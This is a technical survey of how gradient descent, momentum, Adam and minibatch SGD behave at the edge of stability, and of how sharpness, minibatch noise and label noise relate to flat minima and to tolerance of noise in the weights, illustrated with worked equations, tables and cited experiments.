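dx/dt = (ηS − 2)x

dS/dt = α − ½ηβx²

Here, α is the amount by which ordinary descent would raise the sharpness per step, and β is the squared length of ∇S. Regis and Chewi (2026) point out in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* that these equations are of the Lotka–Volterra type, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. The oscillation grows while S is above 2/η, and a large enough oscillation brings S back down.

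If α and β are constant, the solutions are closed cycles. Over a full cycle x returns to its starting value, so ηS − 2 must average zero, which makes the average sharpness exactly 2/η. The average of x² is 2α/(ηβ), so faster progressive sharpening leads to larger oscillations. In practice α and β vary and large cycles shrink, but Regis and Chewi argue that the averages still hold.

### Catapults

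A similar event can occur at the start of training if the step size is too large for the sharpness at the random starting point. The loss rises sharply, then the weights reach a flatter region and training proceeds. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism. With one unstable eigenvalue, training at the edge of stability resembles a series of catapults, each triggered by progressive sharpening.

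A single catapult can be calculated exactly in the two-weight model. Gradient descent starts at (a, b) = (3, 0.3), close to the minimum at (3, 1/3), with η = 0.25, so the sharpness limit is 8. The last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights.

| Step | Error 1 − ab | Loss | Sharpness at the end of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 9.13 |
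| 5 | −0.34 | 0.057 | 9.04 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.381 | 8.23 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.397 | 7.51 |
| 15 | −0.42 | 0.090 | 6.79 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 6.66 |

The loss rises to almost 80 times its starting value, then falls to zero as the weights settle at about (2.55, 0.39). The sharpness there is 6.66, still far above the sharpness of 2 at the flattest minimum, (1, 1).

The feedback equations explain why the catapult stopped there. On the valley floor of this model there is no progressive sharpening, so α is zero, and the equations keep (S − 2/η)² + ½βx² constant as long as β is constant. The oscillation is small at the start and end, so the sharpness should finish about as far below the limit as it started above it. Here it started 1.1 above and finished 1.3 below. If it had started only slightly above the limit, it would therefore have dropped only slightly.

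### The central flow

Following every jump is difficult, especially once several eigenvalues have reached the limit and the oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen and colleagues instead looked for an equation for the average path. Averaged over time, the displacement x is zero, so the second term of the expansion above disappears. The average of x² is the variance of the oscillation, σ². On the time scale of gradient flow, where one gradient descent step takes time η, the average path follows

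dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and σ² sets the strength of the penalty. We can find σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S·∇L − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

For example, suppose the loss falls by 3 per unit of distance in some direction, and the sharpness rises by 6 per unit in that direction and doesn't change in any other. Then σ² is 2 × 18/36 = 1. The penalty contributes an opposing slope of ½ × 1 × 6 = 3, which cancels the descent in that direction, while the weights keep descending in all the others.

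In general, substituting σ² into the flow removes the component of −∇L along ∇S. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Inside this region, it is ordinary gradient flow. When the flow reaches the boundary, it moves along the boundary and returns to the interior if ordinary gradient flow would start to reduce the sharpness.

In this description, a larger step size η moves the weights along the flow faster and shrinks the permitted region. Shrinking the region changes which solution training reaches.

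The central flow also explains how the loss can go up and down yet still fall over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises, though it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The actual weights are on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than along the central flow. With one unstable eigenvalue, it is higher on average by half the curvature times the variance, or σ²/η.

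When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The oscillations it describes must stop all those eigenvalues from rising further and must lie only along their eigenvectors. These conditions determine the matrix uniquely, but finding it requires solving an optimisation problem at each moment.

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, so the evidence for it is experimental. They tested it on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and a recurrent network, using part of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. In the vision-transformer run, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the variance of oscillations that looked erratic from step to step.

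The flow was less accurate at larger step sizes. On some problems, small errors in its estimate of the oscillations built up, and large spikes in the loss could also make it inaccurate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, than with squared error. The networks were small because simulating the flow takes a lot of computation, but the edge of stability also appears in much larger experiments, such as training on ImageNet.

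### Models that keep the oscillation

The central flow holds the sharpness S at exactly 2/η, so it leaves out the cycles around that value. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models these cycles with three coupled equations. The centre of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, its direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and its size x obeys dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x. Each simulation step requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, but doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

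In this model the oscillation needs time to grow, so the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude. The sharpness follows the same pattern when actual gradient descent reaches the edge of stability. The delay also produces a spike in the loss, because the oscillation turns the path abruptly once it is large enough to affect it.

Marion tested two remedies on a small network with 400 training images. Simulating the centre's motion in finer steps suppressed the spike but left the self-stabilisation intact, which suggests that the spike comes from steps that are too coarse at the turn. Starting from a larger minimum level of oscillation reduced both the spike and the overshoot. Marion suggests that a little noise along the top eigenvector might stabilise large training runs, but hasn't tested this at scale.

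Rod flow, the model in the first paper by Regis and Chewi, treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and extent. The original model worked only if it was started after the edge of stability was well established, because the extent included both the oscillation and the downhill movement between steps, which are similar in size at the onset. In their later paper, Regis and Chewi removed the downhill movement from the extent, and the revised model followed gradient descent through the onset.

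In exact arithmetic, the oscillation would shrink towards zero during stable training and then take a long time to grow back after the sharpness crossed the limit. In real runs, rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ keep it from disappearing. Rod flow also needed an artificial floor on the size of the oscillation, imitating this rounding, to get the timing right.

The two flows turn out to have a common source, a function of two weight settings that Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, named the edge coupling:

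A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is a gradient descent step from w to w′. Setting its gradient with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. Both conditions hold only if the weights stay fixed or alternate between two points, as in the quartic bowl above.

Regis and Chewi derive rod flow by moving the midpoint of w and w′ downhill on the edge coupling while moving their half-difference uphill. If they replace the loss with its local quadratic approximation and require the sharpness to stay within the limit, they get the central flow instead. Rod flow averages out the jumps from one side of the valley to the other, while the central flow also averages out the slower cycle in which the oscillation grows and shrinks.

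This was tested on a small network with two eigenvalues at the limit set by the step size. At any moment, gradient descent oscillated along a single direction, but that direction shifted back and forth between the two eigenvectors. Averaged over 250 steps, the covariance of the oscillations nearly matched the covariance in the central flow.

On a fully connected network and a convolutional network, rod flow stayed three to four times closer to gradient descent than any other flow, but the central flow was slightly closer on a vision transformer. These networks had between about 30,000 and 160,000 parameters. All of these flows describe only full-batch training, and nobody has yet proved a bound on how far rod flow or the central flow can deviate from gradient descent on general networks.

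### Momentum and Adam

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average, m. In one common form, each step sets m to βm + (1 − β)∇L(w) and then subtracts ηm from w, where β is usually about 0.9. Gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel in this average, so gradient descent with momentum can remain stable in a sharper valley.

We can find the new limit by asking when the weights on the bowl ½Sw² would alternate between w and −w. In that case m must also change sign at every step, so −m = βm + (1 − β)Sw. The new value of m is therefore (1 − β)Sw/(1 + β), and η times this must equal the jump of 2w. This gives

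S = 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β))

With β = 0.9 the limit is 38/η, far above 2/η. Much of the difference comes from the factor 1 − β, which scales down each new gradient. In the other common form of momentum, which lacks that factor, the limit is 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, uses momentum and divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these square roots, Adam becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), called the preconditioned sharpness, exceeds the limit for momentum. Regis and Chewi found that in runs with the usual β of 0.9, Adam kept the preconditioned sharpness within a few per cent of 38/η.

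Adam doesn't hold the ordinary sharpness at any fixed value. In a model with one weight, a curvature of 1,000 and an entry of 10 in the preconditioner P give a preconditioned sharpness of 100. If the gradients double in size, the entry eventually rises to 20 and the preconditioned sharpness falls to 50, although the loss is as sharp as before. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, so it lowers the preconditioned sharpness in the same way. A large step size is therefore weaker evidence of a flat solution in Adam than in plain gradient descent.

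Oscillation still favours flatter regions under these methods. Cohen and colleagues studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a simpler version with one step size shared by all the weights. At the edge of stability, the simpler version adjusts its actual step size to about 2/S, the largest stable value at the current weights. Its nominal step size η only affects how strongly the oscillations penalise sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues removed that penalty from the central flow, the loss fell faster at first but more slowly in the long run, because the weights entered sharper regions where only smaller steps were stable.

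### Why does the sharpness rise to the limit?

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. In 2023, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington showed that progressive sharpening also occurs in simplified models with quadratic outputs. In February 2026, Regis and Chewi still listed its mechanism in neural networks as unexplained.

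Litman offered a partial answer two months later, based on a simple calculation. Let d be one step of gradient descent, so that ∇L = −d/η at its start, and let c be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The loss then changes by −‖d‖²/η + ½c‖d‖², which rearranges to

‖d‖²(2/η − c) = 2 × (fall in the loss)

Now add this up over a whole run. Write E for the sum of the squared step lengths. The average curvature, with each step weighted by its squared length, is

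2/η − 2 × (total fall in the loss)/E

The loss can fall by only a limited amount, so the last term shrinks towards zero if E keeps growing. The average curvature along the steps then approaches 2/η, wherever the run started. Litman confirmed this on a small network at four step sizes.

The argument requires E to keep growing, but E levels off in a run that settles early. On a bowl with a curvature of 50, starting from w = 1 with η = 0.01, the loss falls by 25 and E adds up to only 1/3. The formula then gives 200 − 150 = 50, which is the correct curvature but is well below the edge of stability at 200. The theorem therefore shows that if a run keeps taking substantial steps while its loss stays bounded, the weighted average of the curvature along those steps must approach 2/η. Individual steps can still be far from that value, and the theorem doesn't predict how long a run spends near it.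 It also doesn't explain why the curvature of a neural network rises during the smooth early phase, when the steps are often getting smaller. Finally, it requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks unless their kinks are smoothed out.

### Where training stops

None of these mechanisms pushes the weights towards flatter solutions once the sharpness is below 2/η. The oscillation then dies away and the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow, which can increase the sharpness again. Training at the edge of stability therefore tends to end with the sharpness near 2/η, even when much flatter minima exist.

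Regis and Chewi illustrate this with the loss √(1 + x²y²), which has its lowest value, 1, everywhere on both axes. The sharpness at a point on the y-axis is y², so the minima get flatter towards the origin. If gradient descent starts near a minimum that is too sharp, it bounces across the y-axis and moves inwards until the sharpness is around 2/η. With a step size of η = 0.5, it stops near y = 2 or y = −2, even though the minima closer to the origin are flatter.

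## Does minibatch noise also favour flat minima?

Estimating each gradient from a small random batch adds noise to training, which usually leads to flatter minima than full-batch training reaches at the same step size. Minima become unstable at a lower curvature with small batches than with full batches, and noise in the labels makes the weights drift along a valley floor where plain gradient descent would have stopped. But this drift reduces the noise in the gradients rather than the sharpness, and in networks with several outputs it can end at a sharper minimum.

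### Separating noise from step size

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a batch of B training examples at each step and moves the weights by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L_B(wₜ)

where L_B is the average loss over the batch. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error that averages zero over the possible batches. Doubling a small batch roughly halves the variance of this error. Most people shuffle the n training examples, split them into n/B batches, use each batch once and then shuffle again. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) describes this as the variant most often used for large networks. One pass through the data is an epoch.

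The error in a minibatch gradient moves the weights by η times its length, so a larger step size also means more noise. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, separated the effects of step size and noise by taking k steps of size η/k on each batch. To a first approximation, this moves the weights as far per batch as one step of size η, with the same noise, but in smaller steps. They trained a Wide-ResNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and tuned the step size separately for each k. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with k = 1 to 88.8% with k = 16, even though the network trained with k = 16 made 16 times as many updates.

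If the noise alone were responsible for the good test accuracy, k should have made little difference. The experiment therefore suggests that the finite size of the steps matters. We can't tell from it whether the gradient penalty or the stability limit matters more, because both depend on the size of an individual step.

### A penalty on the gradients of single batches

The calculation behind the full-batch gradient penalty also works for minibatches. Split the training set into two batches, with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the starting point. A step on batch 1 moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the gradient of batch 2 to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After a step on each batch, the weights are therefore at about

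w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order the last term is η²H₁g₂, so the average over the two orders is ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). The corresponding term for gradient flow on L, run for the same total time of 2η, is ½η²(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂). This includes two terms that SGD lacks, in which a batch's Hessian multiplies its own gradient. The SGD average minus the gradient flow term is therefore −½η²(H₁g₁ + H₂g₂), which equals −¼η² times the gradient of ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖².

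Smith and colleagues proved the general result. Averaged over all orders of the batches, one epoch of SGD stays close to gradient flow on the modified loss

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4) × (the average of ‖∇L_B(w)‖² over the batches)

The average squared batch gradient is the squared full gradient plus the variance between batches. The first part gives the full-batch penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖². For randomly composed batches, the second part gives, on average,

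(η/4B) × (n − B)/(n − 1) × V(w)

where V is the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the full gradient. When batches are small, this part dominates, and the strength of the penalty depends on η/B. Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes did give similar test accuracy at the same η/B, as long as the batches weren't too large.

Suppose that at some minimum half the examples have a gradient of 3 and half have a gradient of −3. The full gradient is zero, so the full-batch penalty is zero, but with batches of one example the minibatch penalty is 9η/4. The minibatch penalty can therefore keep pushing the weights along a valley floor. But at an interpolating solution every example has zero gradient, so the minibatch penalty is zero too.

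The derivation requires the combined size of all the steps in an epoch to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation because an epoch can contain thousands of steps. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also object that the approximation holds only for a finite time, so it can't explain which minima SGD prefers in the long run.

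Smith and colleagues first trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without adding the penalty to the loss. The best step size for test accuracy was 1/64, which was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. They then trained with a step size of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss, replacing its η with an adjustable coefficient. The best coefficient was also 1/64. We would expect this match if the penalty explained the benefit of large steps, but an explicit gradient penalty also makes sharp regions unstable, so the match isn't conclusive.

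### Why small batches tighten the stability limit

Take a model with one parameter that fits every example exactly at w*. Each batch has its own curvature, h_B, and a step on that batch multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − ηh_B. Let h be the average curvature and v the variance of h_B between batches. Each step then multiplies the average squared displacement by

(1 − ηh)² + η²v

This is at most 1 when h + v/h ≤ 2/η. With the full batch, v is zero and the condition reduces to the familiar h ≤ 2/η. Smaller batches increase v, which tightens the limit on h.

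For example, suppose half the examples in a large training set have a curvature of 200 and the rest have none. The average is 100 whatever the batch size, but the largest stable step size changes:

| Batch size | Variance of batch curvature | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 16 | 625 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.0160 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0100 |

Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E derived a version for many parameters in 2018. As Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, restate it, an interpolating solution is stable if the largest eigenvalue of

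(I − ηH)² + η² × (n − B)/(B(n − 1)) × Σ

is at most 1. Here Σ measures how much the Hessians of individual examples vary. Wu, Ma and E called its largest eigenvalue the non-uniformity. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a minimum can violate it and still be stable.

With many parameters, noise also changes which measure of curvature matters. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the gradients of the network's output on them are all at right angles to one another, each with a squared length of 100. With squared error, each example's loss then has a curvature of 100 along its own gradient and zero along the others. The full Hessian is the average over examples, so it has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1, giving a sharpness of 0.1 and a trace of 100.

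Full-batch gradient descent is stable here for any η up to 20. With a batch of one example, a step multiplies the displacement along that example's direction by 1 − 100η, so stability requires η to be at most 0.02. The limit now applies to the trace of the Hessian, which by the same reasoning can be at most 2B/η for a batch of B examples.

Wu and Su proved that this holds more generally for batches of one. For squared error and a single output, any interpolating solution that is stable in the mean-square sense has a Hessian trace of at most 2/η. An earlier bound by Ma and Ying grew with the number of parameters, which made it very loose for large networks. Ma and Ying also considered stability of higher powers of the displacement. If a solution is mean-square stable, the fourth power of the output's derivative with respect to any one weight, averaged over the examples, is at most 4B/η². If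 it is stable in fourth powers, the average eighth power of that derivative is at most 16B³/η⁴. These bounds exclude minima where a few examples have very large gradients, even if the average curvature is low.

### The edge of stochastic stability

These conditions say which minima SGD can stay near, but not whether training gets close to the limit. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that it usually does. They measured batch sharpness, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on larger gradients:

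batch sharpness = E[∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B] / E[‖∇L_B‖²]

Here H_B is the Hessian of the batch loss and E is the average over batches. In the example with 1,000 perpendicular gradients, batch sharpness is 100/B, so the stability limit is exactly where batch sharpness reaches 2/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, whatever the batch size. Ordinary sharpness levelled off below that value, and the smaller the batch, the lower it was.

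Minibatch training always jitters, even in a flat region, so oscillation alone doesn't show that curvature is limiting training. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore increased the step size or reduced the batch size partway through training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, either change set off a catapult into a flatter region, even though the ordinary sharpness was below both the old limit and the new one. Before that point, the same changes caused no catapult.

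Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector, S the sharpness, and α the amount by which ordinary descent raises S per step. For S to stay level, x² must average 2α/(η‖∇S‖²), with or without noise. Each step multiplies x² by (1 − ηS)² and, on average, adds η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the eigenvector. To balance this addition, the factor must be slightly below 1, which puts S below 2/η by about

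η²σ²‖∇S‖²/(4α)

With η = 0.01 and a limit of 200, their fully connected network levelled off at a sharpness of about 208 with the full batch and 191 with batches of 50. The drop was much larger for a convolutional network, from 202 to 131. The formula predicts a gap proportional to 1/B, but the fitted exponent for the fully connected network was −1.27 rather than −1.

Two of Andreyev and Beneventano's results fit this account poorly. They found no consistent power law between the gap and the batch size, and when they added artificial Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. The formula of Liao and colleagues depends on the variance of the gradient noise, so artificial noise should lower the sharpness too. Real batches also differ from one another in curvature, which adding noise to the gradients does not reproduce, and the one-parameter example shows how these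 differences in curvature can cause instability.

### Momentum reverses its effect

In full-batch training, momentum lets gradient descent stay stable in sharper valleys. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite with small batches. They used the common form of momentum that keeps a running sum of gradients and multiplies the old sum by β at each step. Batch sharpness levelled off at about

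- 2(1 − β)/η with small batches, and
- 2(1 + β)/η with large ones.

With β = 0.9, these levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a factor of 19 apart.

The difference depends on whether successive gradients cancel. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, the gradient along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step, so momentum's running sum stays small. Gradients from small batches are mostly unrelated noise and don't cancel like this. Each one eventually moves the weights by a total of η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times its length. With β = 0.9, momentum therefore acts like a step size ten times as large. In the experiments, SGD with momentum and plain SGD with this larger step size levelled off at about the same sharpness, though they followed different paths.

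For a training set of 8,000 images, "small" batches contained up to 16 images. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes between the two regimes, where the level rises gradually with batch size. The experiments covered fairly simple image tasks with squared error. Nobody has proved that batch sharpness determines stability when training uses momentum.

### Label noise and drift along the valley

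Noise can also flatten a solution without any instability. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so plain gradient descent stops reducing it once the error r reaches zero. If the label is not fixed at 1 but chosen at random to be 0.8 or 1.2 at each step, the error never settles at zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking.

With η = 0.1, gradient descent from (3, 1) stopped at (2.79, 0.358), where the sharpness is 7.94. Label noise halves the remaining imbalance roughly every 1,000 to 1,600 steps, so the weights eventually jitter around (1, 1), the flattest minimum.

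The minibatch penalty gives the general rule. Take a network with one output that fits the clean labels exactly, and let the label noise have variance s². With squared error, the gradient of one example is the noise times the gradient of the output, up to sign. Its average squared length is s² times the squared gradient of the output, and the average of that squared gradient over the examples is the Hessian trace. The penalty on the valley floor is therefore

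(ηs²/4B) × (Hessian trace)

The clean training loss is constant along the floor, so nothing opposes the penalty there, and the weights drift towards a smaller trace. The drift is slow, taking a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

Guy Blanc and three colleagues analysed this kind of drift in 2020. In 2021, Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee proved that SGD with label noise favours flat minima. That same year, Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora developed a general theory of what SGD does after it reaches zero loss.

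### When noise leads to a sharper minimum

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that these label-noise results cover only networks with a single output. With several outputs, the penalty weights each output's squared gradient by the variance of its label noise, while the trace weights all outputs equally, so reducing either the penalty or the trace need not reduce the other.

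They solved the case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. Their solution minimises the loss plus the minibatch penalty in the limit of small steps, rather than following training step by step. The network has minima of arbitrarily high trace, but all the minima that the penalty favours have the same trace. This trace is the lowest possible only if the label noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs.

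For a network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs that learns to copy its input, their formula gives the following values.

| Ratio of noise levels (standard deviations) | Hessian trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 145.7 |

At the flattest minimum, each output has an average squared gradient of 4. With a noise ratio of 100, the penalty reduces this to 2.8 for the noisy output and raises it to 143 for the quiet one. This lowers the total gradient noise but makes the minimum 18 times as sharp, measured by the trace.

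When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training a linear network, the trace stopped rising, so minibatch noise was causing the rise. They also tested small nonlinear networks: ReLU networks (on synthetic data and MNIST), a recurrent network and a simplified transformer. In all of them, unequal label noise led to a larger trace than equal noise did.

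In the main comparisons, Xu and colleagues made the noise unequal by reducing it on some outputs, so those runs also had less noise overall. Only the ratio of the noise levels matters in the linear theory, but in the nonlinear networks weaker noise may account for part of the difference. The noise was also artificial and often very large. They suggest that noise may be naturally unequal in language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others, but they didn't test this on a language model. Their theory also leaves out the edge of stability, and they say that large steps might suppress the sharpening.

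### Is the noise necessary?

The minibatch penalty arises because the batches differ and training uses them one after another, so it doesn't require randomness. Smith and colleagues show that if a second epoch uses the same batches in reverse order, the two epochs together follow the modified loss without averaging over random orders.

Full-batch training can imitate the effect. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, calculated that if the full-batch loss is modified to penalise the variance of the gradients between examples, two full-batch steps match two half-batch steps on average, up to errors of order η³.

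In their 2021 paper *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Jonas Geiping and colleagues used full-batch training to match the test accuracy of a well-tuned minibatch baseline on CIFAR-10. Plain full-batch training did worse, and they closed the gap with changes that included an explicit gradient penalty. Good test accuracy on this task doesn't require minibatch noise. But the penalty also makes sharp regions unstable, so the result doesn't show which effect of the noise the penalty replaced.

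Without such a replacement, noise can change whether large steps help. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks that extend the two-weight model by giving each input its own pair of weights. It cites earlier theory on recovering a signal that depends on only a few inputs, where large steps improve the solutions that SGD finds but worsen those that full-batch gradient descent finds.

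## Do flat solutions tolerate noise in their weights?

A network's weights often change after training, when engineers round them to save memory or train the network further on a new task. Near a minimum, flatness determines how much such changes raise the training loss, but the relevant measure of flatness depends on the kind of change. Full-batch gradient descent limits only the sharpness, whereas the damage from random noise depends on the Hessian trace. In experiments on language models, however, large steps late in training do lead to weights that tolerate rounding better.

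### Average and worst-case damage

A small displacement δ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. If δᵢ is the part of the displacement along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, this equals

½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λₚδₚ²)

Independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every weight also has variance σ² along every eigenvector of the Hessian. Each δᵢ² therefore averages σ², and the expected rise in loss is ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the Hessian's trace.

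For any perturbation of length ρ, the squares δᵢ² add up to ρ². The sum above is largest when the whole displacement lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the worst rise is ½ρ² times the sharpness.

As an example, suppose networks A and B each have 1,000 weights.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalues | one of 200, 999 of zero | 1,000 of 1 |
| Sharpness | 200 | 1 |
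| Trace | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected rise from noise with σ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Worst rise for a perturbation of length ρ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Random noise does five times as much damage to B, while the worst perturbation does 200 times as much damage to A.

The two perturbations in the table have different lengths. Noise of 0.01 in each of 1,000 weights has a length of about 0.32. The worst perturbation of that length would raise A's loss by 10, which is 1,000 times the average increase from the noise. The difference is so large because random noise lies almost entirely in A's flat directions. B has neither flat nor steep directions, so every perturbation of that length raises its loss by about 0.05.

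The rise in A's loss also varies widely around its average, because it depends on a single random number, the displacement along the steep direction. Half of all draws raise the loss by less than 0.005, but about one in twenty raises it by more than 0.04. In B, the variations in a thousand small contributions largely cancel, so the rise is nearly always between 0.045 and 0.055.

### What the step size guarantees

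At a step size of η = 0.01, full-batch gradient descent can stay near a minimum with a sharpness of up to 200. A's sharpness is at this limit and B's is far below it, yet B tolerates less random noise in its weights.

If the step-size limit holds the sharpness to at most 2/η, a perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by at most about ρ²/η. For random noise with standard deviation σ in each of p weights, the limit implies only that the Hessian's p eigenvalues add up to at most 2p/η, so the expected rise is at most about pσ²/η. With 1,000 weights, σ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, that bound is 10, and it gets looser as the network grows. The expected rise in real networks is usually much smaller because most of their eigenvalues are close to zero, but the step-size limit isn't why those eigenvalues are small.

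Training on one example at a time can give a stronger guarantee. Where Wu and Su's limit of 2/η on the trace applies, the expected rise is at most σ²/η, or 0.01 in this example. Network A just meets the limit on the trace, and network B exceeds it.

### Where the quadratic estimate fails

All these figures assume that the loss is quadratic around the minimum, which becomes less accurate as the noise grows. The two-weight model f(x) = abx shows the error exactly. At a minimum with ab = 1, additive noise raises the expected loss by

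½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴

The first term is the trace estimate, and the second comes from the product of the two noise terms. At (1, 1), the second term adds 0.5% to the estimate when σ is 0.1 and 50% when σ is 1.

Real losses often rise more steeply on one side of a minimum than on the other, unlike a quadratic, which rises equally on both. In *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019), He, Huang and Yuan examined a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Along one direction, at distances between 0.6 and 2 from the solution, the slope of the loss was below 0.03 on one side and above 0.45 on the other. Moving from 0.6 to 2 therefore adds less than 0.05 to the loss on the gentle side and more than 0.6 on the steep side. They tested five image networks on four datasets and always found directions in which one side was more than twice as steep as the other.

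But they searched among directions whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, so moving along one raises all the weights or lowers them all. Independent noise moves the weights by only about σ along any one such direction, which is usually too little to reach the steep part. This asymmetry probably matters more for coordinated changes to the weights, such as further training.

Low curvature can also come from confident outputs in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right answer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives the Hessian for the weights of the final layer. For one example, its trace is

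‖h‖² × (1 − the sum of the squared class probabilities)

where h is the input to that layer. The second factor approaches zero as one probability approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's output is 4 higher than the other's before the outputs are converted to probabilities. Its probability is then 98.2%, and the second factor is 0.035. Doubling the weights of the final layer raises the lead to 8 and cuts the factor more than 50-fold, to 0.0007, without changing any of the network's decisions.

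Tolerance to noise improves much less than the fall in curvature suggests. Suppose noise in the weights changes the lead of 8 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4. The quadratic estimate of the expected rise in loss is 0.003, but the true value is about 0.06. In about 2% of draws the noise reverses the decision, and the loss in those cases is far higher than the curvature at the minimum predicts.

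Finally, the average loss can be flat even when the losses on individual examples are steep, because their gradients only have to cancel out. Opazo's example has three copies of the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The model does best by giving label 1 a probability of two-thirds. Reducing the weight difference behind this prediction by 1% raises the loss by about 0.0023 on each example with label 1 and lowers it by about 0.0046 on the other, so the average hardly changes. Opazo makes the equivalent change to the input and shows that a published robustness formula based on curvature alone underestimates the rise on one of the examples with label 1 by a factor of more than 210.

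### Noise in proportion to each weight

Noise of the same size in every weight does more damage where some weights are very small. An alternative is to multiply each weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random, so that large weights get more noise than small ones. In the two-weight model, the two kinds of noise give very different results:

| Minimum (a, b) | Expected rise, additive noise with σ = 0.1 | Expected rise, proportional noise of 10% |
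|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| (3, 1/3) | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| (10, 1/10) | 0.500 | 0.010 |

Noise proportional to each weight multiplies the product ab by (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so it has the same effect at every minimum. Doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's also leaves the noise's effect on the output unchanged, because the noise in each layer scales with the weights.

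Barrett and Dherin tested their prediction that networks trained with larger steps tolerate more noise in their weights. They trained networks on MNIST with six step sizes from 0.001 to 0.25, then added noise with a standard deviation of up to 300% of each weight's size and averaged the results over 100 random draws. Test accuracy fell less in the networks trained with larger steps.

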